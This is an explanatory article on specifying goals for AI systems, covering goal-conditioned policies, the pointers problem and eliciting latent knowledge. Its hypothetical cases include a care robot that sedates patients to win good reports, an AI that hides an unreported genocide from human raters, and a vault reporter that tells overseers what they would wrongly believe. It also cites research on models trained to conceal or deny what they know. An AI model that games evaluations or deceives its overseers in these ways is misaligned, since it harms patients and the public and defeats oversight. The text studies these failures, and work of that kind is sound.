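# Expressing intended goals in an AI system's learned concepts

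## What it means to point an AI system at a goal

Goal specification means telling an AI system which outcome to bring about. In the most familiar method, reinforcement learning, engineers write a reward function, a rule that scores what the system does, and train the system until its behaviour earns high scores. Training stores the goal somewhere in the network through many small corrections, so changing the goal means training again. Other systems first learn how their surroundings work, or how people and robots have behaved in them, and then take a goal as an input alongside the camera image or text, so the designer can change the goal by changing that input.

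Pointing an AI system at a concept it has learned is attractive because that concept may already be close to what the designer means. A network that predicts human writing well probably has internal representations of kindness, debt and toothache, and selecting one of these looks easier than building it from rewards. Whether it is easier depends on how the designer selects the concept. A goal pointer is whatever the designer uses to tell the system which goal to pursue, and its referent is what the pointer actually selects, in the system's model or in the world. The designer controls the pointer, but the referent depends on what the system has learned.

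### What the system has learned

A world model, in the usual technical sense, is a learned predictor that computes the next state of an environment from its present state and an action. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) gives this definition and warns that the term's meaning varies considerably between research communities. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) requires only that a network encode the current state of the world in simplified form, whether or not it can also predict the effect of an action. In the paper's example, a robot vacuum cleaner's network receives a camera image of a living room and computes the robot's position on a floor plan, which determines where the wheels go next.

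Their formal definition compares two ways of getting the floor plan. Let *w* be the state of the room, α(*w*) the camera image, and *f*₁ the first part of the network's computation. A function *g* computes the position from the network's inner state, while a function φ, which a person can understand, computes it directly from the state of the room. The network contains a world model when *g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*), at least approximately. Li and colleagues require *g* to be simple, because a sufficiently complex *g* could work out the position itself, and its success would then reveal little about the network.

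An ontology is the set of objects, properties and states that a system or a person uses to model the world. A robot vacuum cleaner's ontology might contain walls, free floor and its own position, but no sleeping child. A parent who wants the machine to stay away from the cot during naps has a clear goal, but nothing in that ontology corresponds to that goal.

A latent variable is a quantity that a model infers from observations and never observes directly. Li and colleagues give the example of a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. The network received only text, but what comes next in a review depends partly on the writer's feeling about the product, which is the latent variable. A single unit inside the network turned out to track the tone of the text closely enough to rank with the best sentiment classifiers of the time.

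The activity of that unit is an internal representation, a pattern of numbers inside the network (its "activations") that varies with something outside the network. Researchers usually look for a representation with a probe, a small function, often linear, that they train to predict that outside thing from the activations. They can also change a representation directly. The network produced unfavourable reviews when the experimenters held the unit at zero, and favourable ones when they held it at one. Li and colleagues treat the unit as a model of the reviewer's state of mind. That seems a little generous, since human labellers judged the tone of the text, which may not match how the reviewer felt.

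### How a goal becomes an input

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes a goal-conditioned policy as π(*a* | *s*, *g*), the probability of action *a* given the state *s* and the goal *g*. In the simplest case, the system gets a reward of 1 during training when the state matches the goal and 0 otherwise. After training, the same network behaves differently when given a new *g*.

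This notation obscures the two parts of a goal, which the survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines as a compact code that goes into the system and a function that measures how far the system has achieved the goal. The code has no meaning until training ties it to an outcome, which may be one that nobody intended.

A system's conditioning vocabulary is the range of inputs a designer can use to tell it what outcome to produce. The simplest such input is a target return, a single number. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Decision Transformer* that a sequence model can take a return-to-go, the sum of rewards remaining in an episode, and generate actions to match. Numbers also steer π0.7, a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) had people grade training episodes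 for quality from 1 to 5 and mark the mistakes, and they gave the model these labels along with each episode's length. At run time they always request quality 5, no mistakes, and a length towards the short end of the range in the data.

A target state or image carries far more detail. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a network on over a million hours of video, then added a predictor trained on less than 62 hours of robot arm footage. The operator supplies a photograph of the finished job, which the network encodes as *z*. A planner then searches for the actions *a* that minimise ‖*P*(*a*) − *z*‖₁, the distance between *z* and the predicted encoding *P*(*a*) of the scene after those actions. The arm carries out the first action, the camera takes a new picture, and the planner starts again. On arms in two laboratories that do not appear in the training data, the system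 picked up an object and put it where the photograph showed it in 80% of trials with a cup and 65% with a box. These tasks also required two photographs of intermediate stages.

A logical formula can express an order of events, such as visiting the kitchen and then the fridge (the example in *Exploiting Contextual Structure to Generate Useful Auxiliary Tasks* (2023)), which a photograph cannot do because it shows only one moment. Linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, dates from 1977, and *Jaxolotl* (2026) notes its growing use for specifying tasks to multi-task agents. In *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026) condition a policy on such formulas. One of their tasks, for a robot on a plane with coloured zones, is **F** red ∧ **FG** yellow, which means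 that the robot must enter a red zone at some point and eventually stay in yellow for good. The right move from a given spot depends on whether the robot has already been to red, so an automaton tracks what remains to be done. The formula specifies the timing exactly but doesn't define what counts as yellow. A separate labelling function does that by assigning to every state the basic propositions that hold in it.

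Most people would probably express a goal in sentences, and Assran and colleagues think that language may suit robots outside the laboratory better than photographs do. There is more than one way to connect a sentence to what it refers to. π0.7 learns from episodes that people have described in words, and Ai and colleagues tested it on deliberately odd requests such as "pick up an object I would use to eat soup". The textbook describes another method, in which a vision-language model turns the camera image into one vector and the sentence into another, and the reward is the cosine of the angle between them. Words can also be combined with other ways of expressing a goal. A single π0.7 prompt can include the task of peeling vegetables, the step of picking up the peeler, a quality of 5, and pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later. Ai and colleagues add the pictures partly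 because some things, such as the look of a neatly folded T-shirt, are hard to put into words.

A designer can also bypass the ordinary inputs and write a vector into the activations. In *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), a robot received an instruction to pick up one object and put it in a basket. The experimenters left the instruction and camera images unchanged but edited two or three features, each a small three-dimensional block of activation space, at the position of the noun. In 60 trials with three pairs of objects, the arm reached for the other object every time and got it into the basket in 93% of trials. The experimenters also tried single concept directions, which are vectors that track a concept when read or change behaviour related to it when added. With these, the arm reached for the other object in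 88% of trials and got it into the basket in 75%.

### Four conditions for success

For a goal pointer to work as its designer intends, the system must have a suitable concept, the designer must be able to find it, the pointer must select that concept rather than a similar one, and the concept must govern what the system does. Some of these conditions can hold while others fail.

An AI system may lack the concept that a goal depends on. V-JEPA 2 predicts in a compressed representation that it learns, and the method is meant to drop unpredictable details, such as the position of each leaf on a tree. Suppose a gardener gives a robot built on it a goal photograph of a hedge with one twig removed. If the hedge has nearly the same encoding with or without the twig, the planner will treat the job as finished before the robot has moved. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that such a model can do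 no more than the information in its representation allows. In this example the search is sound, the photograph is the right one, and the arm follows the plan, but the designer cannot find or select a concept that does not exist.

An engineer may also miss a concept by looking in the wrong place. π0.5, a predecessor of π0.7, receives the robot's joint angles as text but not the gripper's position in space. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* reports a feature that varies with that position, active mainly on unused image slots near the robot's base, which the network seems to use for storage. An engineer who searched only the activations for the joint angles could easily conclude that the model had no such concept, even if the arm's movements depended on it. An unsuitable search method can cause a similar problem. Another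 feature in π0.5 becomes active when the robot recovers from a failed grasp, and its activations form a cone. Methods that look for single directions split the cone among several features, so an engineer who found one of them would have only part of the concept.

A mistaken goal that closely resembles the intended one is harder to notice, because the system appears to work. Asking π0.7 for quality 5 selects, at best, the kind of episode that annotators rated 5. Suppose a dishwashing robot used the same kind of score, but its annotators watched through a camera that never showed the undersides of the plates. An operator who asked for a 5 would get plates that look clean from above but might be dirty underneath. This could happen even if the robot had a good concept of a dirty plate, engineers knew where in the network to find it, and the score reliably controlled the robot's behaviour.

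A pointer can also select the right thing and have no effect. In π0.7's training data, robots clearing a table put the rubbish in the bin and the dishes in a tub. Ai and colleagues observe that when robots always do the same thing in a given scene, a model trained on the data will often ignore the instruction and repeat the habit. They tested this by asking for the reverse, rubbish in the tub and dishes in the bin, and π0.7 did considerably better than its predecessors. A model that fails the test may easily distinguish dishes from rubbish, and the instruction is hardly ambiguous, but the model still repeats the routine from its training data.

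Li and colleagues describe the same gap inside a network. One part of the activations may contain an accurate world model while the output depends entirely on another part. A probe would find the world model but couldn't show whether the output depended on it. To test that, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the output changes, as in the experiment with the review-writing network.

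### The care robot

The designers of a care robot might want it to keep a patient free of pain after surgery. The robot's only inputs are the patient's reports, medical charts and camera images, so it cannot observe the pain directly. Pain is a latent variable, which the robot's world model can at best infer from signs such as a groan, a raised pulse or a complaint. The pointers problem is the difficulty of finding what in such a model corresponds to the thing people care about. Some researchers hope to ease it through natural abstractions, which are high-level concepts that many different learners would arrive at independently.

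The designers could state the goal as a number. Suppose nurses enter a comfort score from 0 to 10 at the end of every shift, the robot has learned from years of these records, and the designers now request a 10. Some of the tens in the records will belong to patients who were comfortable, but others may belong to patients who were heavily sedated or who dislike complaining. For an operation as painful as this one, the records may contain no tens, in which case it is unclear what the request selects.

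They could instead use the sentence "Keep the patient free of pain", which at least states the right goal. But the robot learned what the phrase means from text and labelled episodes, and in hospital records "free of pain" often means that the patient did not complain when a nurse asked. The sentence also leaves out much that any nurse would take for granted, such as that the patient should be awake for some of the day.

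The care robot's designers could also look inside its network, find a concept direction along which activation rises when patients are in pain, and have the planner choose actions that keep that activation low. This is appealing because they wouldn't have to put the goal into words. But the direction might track grimaces, or the likelihood that someone will write "pain" on the chart, and the planner could reduce either without helping the patient. In the experiment with the apple, the researchers could check their edit by watching which object the arm went for, but the care robot's designers would have to check the direction against reports, charts and images, the same evidence the robot used to infer pain.

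## Goals that depend on things nobody observes directly

The care robot's designers cannot observe the pain they want to prevent. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth (2020) argued that the same is true of nearly everything people value. He called the difficulty of saying what such a goal refers to "the primary conceptual barrier to alignment right now".

### Wentworth's argument

Wentworth starts with a simplified person who forms beliefs by the rules of probability. This person's world model is a causal graph, a diagram of variables *X* with arrows from causes to effects. The person picks the action *A* with the highest expected utility, E[*u*(*X*) | do(*A*)], where *u* is a number for how good a state of the world is and do(*A*) means that the person brings *A* about. Real people fall well short of this ideal, but if the problem arises even for an ideal reasoner, human irrationality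 can't be the whole cause.

No one could work out such a large model in full. Wentworth compares it to a computer program that can generate an endless list but computes only the entries someone asks for. A person can therefore care about variables they will never think about. Suppose utility is a sum *u*₁(*X*₁) + *u*₂(*X*₂) + … and a decision affects only *X*₃. The person then only has to compare the expected value of *u*₃(*X*₃) under each option. Another term in the sum may depend on the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai, and that term counts towards utility even though the person never computes it.

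The next premise is that most of the variables in the model are latent, meaning they are inferred rather than observed directly. A person's eyes register light, from which the person infers trees, cars and other people. Even a perfect reasoner couldn't work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it. Utility depends mostly on these inferred things, since people care far more about each other than about the light on their retinas.

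People also care about the true values of these variables, not just their own estimates. Someone whose friend went missing ten years ago may hope that the friend is living happily somewhere, and may never find out. Wentworth also imagines paying a company to engrave some names on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. If the company left the names off, the customers would not get what they wanted, and they would never know. People can estimate utility now, but nothing in the mathematics requires that anyone ever learn its true value.

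A latent variable belongs to a person's model, which may be wrong. The variable may match nothing in an AI system's model, or nothing in the world. An AI that tries to help by using the person's model will predict as poorly as the person does, but if it uses its own model, the inputs to the person's utility function may not exist there. Wentworth defines the pointers problem as finding which functions of which variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to the person's latent variables, and saying what "correspond" means.

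He doesn't think the problem is hopeless. An alien with a very different model of the Earth could still notice that examining one tree reveals a lot about others, so the concept of a tree has predictive power for non-humans too. Later work on natural latents tries to make this idea exact.

### The care robot in numbers

Suppose the care robot can either treat the patient's pain or heavily sedate the patient. Treatment has a 90% chance of leaving the patient free of pain and a 90% chance of yielding a good report. Sedation has only a 30% chance of leaving the patient free of pain, but a 99% chance of yielding a good report, because very drowsy patients seldom complain. A robot that maximises the chance of a good report will sedate the patient, and a robot that maximises the chance that the patient is free of pain will treat the pain.

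The robot could also maximise a nurse's estimate of how likely the patient is to be free of pain. Suppose the nurse assumes that every patient gets the usual treatment. She puts the probability at 0.95 after a good report and 0.45 after a bad one. For treated patients her estimates are exactly right on average, since 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.9. If the robot sedates the patient without telling the nurse, her only mistake is about what the robot did, but her average estimate rises to 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.45 = 0.945, so the robot will sedate.

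If she knows about the sedation and how poorly it works, her estimates will average 0.3, and the robot will choose the treatment.

| What the robot maximises | Treatment | Sedation | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a good report | 0.9 | 0.99 | Sedation |
| Nurse's average estimate, if she assumes the usual treatment | 0.9 | 0.945 | Sedation |
| Nurse's average estimate, if she knows what the robot did | 0.9 | 0.3 | Treatment |
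| Probability that the patient is free of pain | 0.9 | 0.3 | Treatment |

The last two rows agree because an ideal reasoner with an accurate model cannot expect new evidence to move her estimate in a particular direction. A robot that hides nothing from her therefore can't raise her average estimate without making the patient more comfortable. The two goals differ when she doesn't know what the robot did or is wrong about its effects.

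Wentworth concludes that having the AI describe the actions it could take and letting people rank them works only if those people have unlimited computing power and accurate models of the world. Real people can't trace all the consequences of a complicated plan, and they may be wrong about the ones they do trace. Some actions may not even fit their model of the world, as genetic engineering would not have fitted a premodern person's. A nurse who can judge a proposal to sedate a patient can't judge a proposal to give a new compound that leaves patients unable to move or speak and whose effect on pain nobody has studied.

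### Mass graves, strangers and ghosts

Wentworth's best-known case is an AI that learns what people want by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is happening in a country that gets little press coverage. Most of the pictures don't show it, so people rank that world about as high as the same world without the killing. Occasionally a picture shows a news broadcast with a mass grave, and people then rank the world low. The AI may conclude that people dislike mass graves in the news, and look for worlds where the killing isn't reported.

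This is the robot's sedation on a larger scale. The AI has optimised people's estimate of how good a world is, after giving them too little information to estimate it well. But Wentworth points out that calling the estimate wrong assumes that there is a true value to compare it with, and whether there is one is part of the pointers problem.

The AI could learn from what people do instead of asking them, but behaviour also leaves out a great deal. Two people could make identical choices all their lives even though only one of them cares about a particular stranger. If neither can affect the stranger, their choices will never reveal the difference. The difference could still matter a great deal to an AI acting on their behalf, because the AI may be able to affect the stranger. This problem remains even for Wentworth's ideal reasoner, so better theories of human bias would not solve it.

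Ghosts are a harder case still. Someone who values the happiness of ghosts wants the ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, the variable has no referent, and more cameras or more honest reports won't supply one. Wentworth says that talk of such values "actually being satisfied" is a type error, because it feeds the real world into a function that only accepts states of the person's model. At one point he extends this to all human values, which seems too strong given what he says about trees. A variable for pain, like one for trees, surely has a real referent.

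### Whose beliefs the AI should use

Abram Demski, whose earlier posts gave Wentworth the name, thinks that several different problems have been mixed together. One is ontology mismatch, where the AI's model lacks the variable that people care about, as with ghosts. Another is that people can't evaluate whole worlds, so someone has to say what their values would imply if they could think for longer, as with the mass graves. A third is that many different utility functions fit the same behaviour, as with the stranger. Demski adds the problem of giving an AI the aim of serving human values before it has a full description of them, and the risk that it will manipulate people into wanting things that are easier to provide. The distinctions matter in practice because more time to study the pictures would help people notice a genocide but wouldn't add a missing variable to the AI's model.

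His own example of a mismatch is depression. People talk about depression as if it were one hidden cause of many symptoms, while many psychologists think it is a set of conditions that reinforce one another. An AI might model all the links between these conditions without having a single variable for depression, while the people it is helping can only think of depression as a single cause. The AI should be able to help them better than they can help themselves, but it must not merely convince them that the depression is gone.

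Demski suggests that the AI should use models that people judge to track the things they care about. People can believe that someone else's estimate is better than their own, as a patient might defer to a psychiatrist with a long record of successful treatments. They need to believe that the AI's estimate correlates with the truth, not just with their own estimate, because the AI could make the two estimates agree by fooling them. The proposal allows the AI to have an unfamiliar ontology, which seems right, but it depends on people having good grounds for their trust. The care robot's designers would need some reason to trust its estimates of pain besides their agreement with the nurses' notes.

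Demski also disputes Wentworth's assumption that the AI should replace a person's beliefs with better ones. He argues that, from the person's point of view, the best AI shares both their utility function and their prior, meaning the beliefs they hold before seeing the evidence, which determine how the evidence changes their mind. An AI that had the right utility function but believed the moon was made of blue cheese would make plans the person had good reason to reject. If the person trusts the AI's statistical methods, an AI that starts from the person's prior will trust them too, so it loses nothing by using that prior.

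Suppose the nurses assign probability 0.95 to the claim that sedation leaves patients free of pain. A robot that adopted this belief would prefer sedation to treatment. But the nurses would change their minds if they saw good records from thousands of patients. A robot that started from their prior and read those records could arrive at a probability of 0.3, and would then choose treatment.

Human beliefs are often poor, and Demski met considerable resistance when he first proposed this. He answers that the AI should learn the prior people would endorse on reflection, not one inferred from their behaviour or brains. This is reasonable, but nobody has observed a reflectively endorsed prior either, so it is another latent variable to find. Demski also doubts that the AI needs a general method for matching variables between models, since how to handle a mismatch depends on what the person would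 want. Wentworth replied that such a method probably exists. He expects it to work for most concepts and to return an error, rather than a false match, for things like ghosts.

In a review of Wentworth's post, Vanessa Kosoy called the question important but not very new, since de Blanc had described a similar one for a single agent whose ontology changes. She thought the post left out learning. She argued that a person has a prior over many possible world models rather than one fixed model, and that it should be possible to define a utility function that applies to all of them.

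Her formal model begins with an ontological model that never changes. It has a set of states *S*, a reward *r*(*s*) for each state, and rules that allow a range of probabilities, instead of a single one, for moving from one state to another. Each hypothesis *h* about how the world works has its own set of states *S*ₕ and an interpretation map *ι*ₕ that assigns each of those states to a state in *S*. Anything that can happen under the hypothesis must still be possible under the ontological model's rules after this translation. The reward of a state *s* under hypothesis *h* is then *r*(*ι*ₕ(*s*)).

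For the care robot, the ontological model might contain only a patient who is or isn't in pain and loose rules about what causes and relieves the pain. One hypothesis might describe the patient as a pattern of nerve signals, with a map that sorts these patterns into pain and no pain. If the robot came to accept this hypothesis, it would keep its goal, because the reward already applies to these patterns through the map.

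The ontological model can never change, so the robot has to fit whatever it discovers into the model's original terms. Two hypotheses could also describe the same nerve signals and predict the same observations, but have maps that count different patterns as pain. Unless the rules of the ontological model exclude one of the maps, the robot can't use observations to choose between them. Kosoy acknowledges that what such an agent can be guaranteed to learn when hypotheses are indistinguishable in this way is an open question.

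She agrees with Demski that the AI should take on the person's prior, but asks how the AI could then do any better than the person if the person already acts on that prior nearly as well as possible. She answers that the AI has different sensors and means of acting, including a programmable computer, which lets it consider hypotheses that the person could not work through alone.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

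When a system's model contains the variable that people care about, the obvious approach is to ask the system about it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examine how to train a system to answer such questions honestly. They set aside ghosts and borderline cases and consider only straightforward questions to which some answers are clearly wrong. They also assume that the system understands the question, but as Wentworth told a commenter, understanding what people mean does not make a system act on it.

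Christiano and colleagues give the example of a vault that protects a diamond. A network takes in camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions by the vault's machinery, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and a search looks for actions that score well. Some of these actions are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. The network can predict that footage correctly only if its computation represents the tampering somewhere, and this is the sense in which they say the network "knows" about it.

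"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes adding a reporter to an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The reporter is an extra part of the network that uses the AI's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can't label the complicated cases, so the reporter is trained on cases where a weaker AI runs the vault and anyone can see what happened. The hope is that it will also answer honestly when people can't tell what happened.

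Two very different reporters would pass this training. The first, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, translates the predictor's variables into terms people use. For example, the predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, and the direct translator would use these variables to choose between descriptions such as "inside the vault" and "in the robber's bag". The second, the human simulator, computes what a person would conclude from the predicted footage and the actions. The person is right in every training case, so both reporters give the same answers. They differ only when a person would be fooled, which is when the designers need the reporter. If the people who label the training cases sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator has lower training error because it reproduces those mistakes.

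The care robot could also have such a reporter. If the reporter translates, it will give a probability of 0.3 that a sedated patient is free of pain, and a planner that relies on it will choose the treatment. If it simulates the nurse who doesn't know about the sedation, its estimate will average 0.945, and the planner will choose to sedate. No one could have distinguished the two kinds of reporter by their answers about the ordinary patients in the training set.

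Christiano and colleagues then look for better training data. A trusted operator could run the vault, try to fool the other observers, and then supply the correct labels. Suppose the camera has a hundred weaknesses that a person might think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer will now make errors in training. A reporter that simulates an observer who checks all hundred will not make these errors, but it will still fail when the AI exploits a fact about transistors that no human understands.

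AI assistants could help people label harder cases by teaching them more about the world. But training a network to predict something, such as how a protein folds, may be much easier than training one to explain it. People could go further and adopt whichever model predicts best, regardless of how they found it. In the worst case, that model contains nothing that resembles a diamond or a robber, and the designers face Wentworth's problem again.

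Christiano and colleagues deliberately reject a strategy as soon as they can describe one coherent case in which it fails, however improbable, so these counterexamples don't show that failure is likely. They think it plausible on its face that training would produce the direct translator, since the predictor has already inferred what is going on, but they have no reason to count on it.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalized the argument as theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They represent the situation as a causal diagram that marks the agent's decisions and rewards. They call an answer honest if the agent's own model makes it the most probable answer given what the agent observes, and they call an agent robustly capable if it acts optimally under any change in the probabilities that govern its environment. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that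 the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent simulates the evaluator. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator.

One example of the perfect-feedback case is an agent that labels computer code as correct or incorrect. During training, an engineer's labels are always right. Later the agent is given code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find, and its training doesn't determine whether it will report the faults or give the label the engineer would give.

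This second theorem is narrower than the word "impossibility" in the title suggests. It covers only training strategies that are indifferent between all robustly capable agents, and it shows that such a strategy cannot guarantee honesty, not how likely it is to fail. It does not cover methods that inspect the agent's internal representations or favour simple translations over simulations of people. Friedl and colleagues also set aside ontology mismatch by assuming that the agent and its developers share the same set of variables, whereas the care robot's designers would have to deal with both ontology mismatch and the problem of ensuring honesty.

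### What experiments have found

Experimenters can tell whether a reporter is honest only if they know the right answer, so they have to use questions that someone can check. One approach is to train a model to give false answers and then look for the true ones inside it. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) summarises 2023 work in which Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" language models to make systematic errors in certain contexts, such as when the name Bob appeared. Probes on the middle layers could often recover the right answer regardless of the model's output. In 2025, other researchers introduced "secret-keeper" models, which use a piece of information, such as the user's gender, but deny having it when asked.

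Some models conceal information without having been trained to do so for an experiment. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) used Qwen3, a family of Chinese language models trained to withhold correct information they contain about politically sensitive topics. The most effective ways to elicit this information were writing the beginning of the model's answer, showing the model examples of other questions with answers, and training it further on honest responses. The best methods also worked on larger open models. Asking a language model to classify answers came close to the best possible result for detecting false ones, and probes did about as well with less computation.

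This is encouraging, but the failure is different from the one in the vault example. Censorship training suppresses answers that the model would otherwise give, and people had already written those answers down, so a human simulator could give them too. An experiment can distinguish a human simulator from a direct translator only if it includes questions on which people are wrong and the model is right.

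Unsupervised elicitation comes closer to this because it uses no human labels. One method, contrast-consistent search, takes a claim, appends "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another, and looks for a direction in the activations along which the two copies get confident and opposite scores. Another searches for a logically consistent set of true-or-false labels that the model can easily predict from one another. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested the second method on guessing bloggers' gender from their writing, which pretrained models do much better than people. Weak human labels failed to bring out the models' full ability, which is a small real example of human feedback limiting a model.

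The same work includes a case designed to fail. The experimenters decided to prefer any poem that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which of two poems was better. The method did no better than chance. It finds whatever concept is already prominent in the model, so it works only if that is the concept the designer wants.

A method that rewards consistency won't necessarily favor the truth, because a human opinion can be just as consistent. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave language models pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems and added a distraction, such as a character in the prompt who agrees with one of the solutions. Methods that had done well on the plain problems got worse, especially with the most noticeable distractions. When the prompt asked about the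 factual accuracy of a set of political statements, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead.

Canavan and colleagues also tried training on easy questions and testing on hard ones, which is close to the original plan for the vault. They varied the share of correct examples in the training data and mixed in political value judgements to see whether the methods would be less confident about claims with no factual answer. No method was reliable on any of these tests. Combining several methods helped only partly.

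Another approach is to tell the system how good its evaluator is. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) included a description of the evaluator in every training prompt, and after training they described a better evaluator than any in the training data. In one experiment, a small language model saw a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer and had to say whether the answer was right. When the user was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for saying so and *s* for agreeing, where *s* represented how easily the evaluator could be swayed. The prompt stated the value of *s*, which was between 0.5 and 1.5 during training. The researchers then tested the model with prompts that gave *s* as 0.

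False agreement averaged 47.9% for models trained without the labels and 21.6% for models trained with them. The 21.6% figure averages nine runs, of which six learned to follow the label and three kept the original model's habit of agreeing. In a second experiment, on political articles, the labels raised even-handedness from 49.8% to 64.8%, though the same model scored 82.0% before training on biased articles.

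Harris and colleagues present these as small proof-of-concept experiments. The arithmetic task is also easier than the vault. Whenever *s* was below 1, rejecting a wrong answer already earned more reward than agreeing with it, so training under the stricter labels directly rewarded the truth. The model only had to extend a pattern it had seen. The vault's designers have no cases of undetectable tampering in which to reward a truthful report. A description of a perfect evaluator might lead their reporter to say where the diamond is, or to simulate a very careful person watching the same camera.

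## What a target return can and cannot say

The care robot's designers could ask for a high comfort score instead of describing the goal in words or pictures. The robot's behavior would then depend on how the staff in its training records had reached that score.

### From records to a request

Chen and colleagues start with recorded episodes, each a series of states *s*, actions *a* and rewards *r*. For every step *t* they compute the return-to-go, R̂ₜ = *r*ₜ + *r*ₜ₊₁ + … + *r*_T. They then write each episode as a sequence, R̂₁, *s*₁, *a*₁, R̂₂, *s*₂, *a*₂, …, and train a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict each action from the items before it. They use returns-to-go instead of ordinary rewards because the model has to produce actions that lead to a future total, which past rewards don't specify.

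At run time the total future reward isn't known yet, so the operator supplies a target. The model receives the target and the starting state and outputs an action. The environment then gives a reward and a new state, and the program subtracts the reward from the target. The model uses the new state and the reduced target to output its next action. If the operator sets a target of 10 and the first action earns 1, the target for the second action is 9.

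The model predicts the action that someone who went on to collect the requested return would have taken. It does not search for the best action. *Large Sequence Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to "upside-down" reinforcement learning, which gives the network the desired return as a command instead of treating it as a quantity to maximise.

Conditioning a model on a target return can work surprisingly well with poor data. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, an agent had to pick up a key in the first room to open a door in the third. A model trained on 1,000 episodes of random actions succeeded 71.8% of the time, compared with 3.1% for random actions. When Chen and colleagues varied the target widely, the achieved return correlated strongly with it on every task, and almost equaled it on the video game Pong and two simulated running tasks.

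Researchers were still working on the method when *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) appeared. In some newer robots, though, such as π0.7, the number is now one input among several.

### What the number selects

Suppose the care robot checks on a patient every hour for 24 hours and earns one point each time the patient doesn't complain of pain. To rule out luck, assume also that every patient starts in the same condition and the same care always has the same effect. Staff begin each episode with either treatment or sedation, and their later decisions account for the differences in total points.

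Of the 1,000 episodes in the records, 200 have a return of 10. The staff treated the patient in 150 of these and sedated the patient in the other 50. The highest return is 12, which occurs in only 5 episodes, and the staff sedated the patient in 4 of them. A model that has learned the records perfectly will sedate 25% of the time if the designers ask for 10, and 80% of the time if they ask for 12. In both cases the actual return exactly matches the requested one, so a designer who compares only those two numbers will find nothing wrong.

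Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give the general formula. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the probability of action *a* in state *s*, given a requested return *g*, is

β(*a* | *s*) × P(*g* | *s*, *a*) / P(*g* | *s*),

where β(*a* | *s*) is how often the people who produced the data chose that action. Suppose staff sedated 100 of the 1,000 patients. Then β is 0.1 for sedation, half of the sedated patients have a return of 10, and a fifth of all patients do, which gives 0.1 × 0.5 / 0.2 = 0.25. For a return of 12, the same calculation is 0.1 × 0.04 / 0.005 = 0.8.

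A requested return therefore refers to every recorded way of reaching that total, weighted by how often people took it. If the hospital had treated another 200 patients in ways that scored 10, the same request would lead to sedation only 12.5% of the time, even though nothing about pain or sedation had changed.

The designers could have the robot always take the most likely action. It would then treat every patient when asked for 10 and sedate every patient when asked for 12. For continuous actions, Chen and colleagues train by minimising the squared error, which is lowest when the prediction is the average action. If treatment and sedation were doses of 2 mg and 10 mg of the same drug, a request for 10 would produce 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 4 mg, a dose that nobody in the records gave.

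In *Goal-Conditioned Decision Transformer for Multi-Goal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Gajewski, Żurek and colleagues (2024) trained a model to move a cube to different places with a simulated robot arm. They note that "identical returns may correspond to qualitatively different objectives". For example, the arm gets the same score for correctly placing the cube on the left as on the right. Their model therefore receives the desired position as well as the return. The operator always requests a return of 0, the best possible, and changes only the position. In the hardest task, where the reward marked only success or failure, the arm succeeded 97.8% of the time. They didn't test a version without the position, but it is hard to see how one could have determined where to put the cube.

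### Asking for more than anyone achieved

The care robot's designers might ask for a return of 20. No episode in the records reached 20, so P(20 | *s*) is zero and the formula would divide by zero. The network will still output an action, because it accepts any number as input, but the records don't determine which action. The share of sedation rises from 25% to 80% between returns of 10 and 12, so one network might extend the trend and sedate almost everyone, while another might do something no nurse in the records did.

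Models asked for a higher return than any in their training data have sometimes achieved it and sometimes failed. On the video game Seaquest, Chen and colleagues set a target above the best recorded score, and their model reached it. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes models whose achieved return follows the target up to about the best return in the data, then drops sharply for higher targets. A model's reliability depends on the quality of the data and the design of the network.

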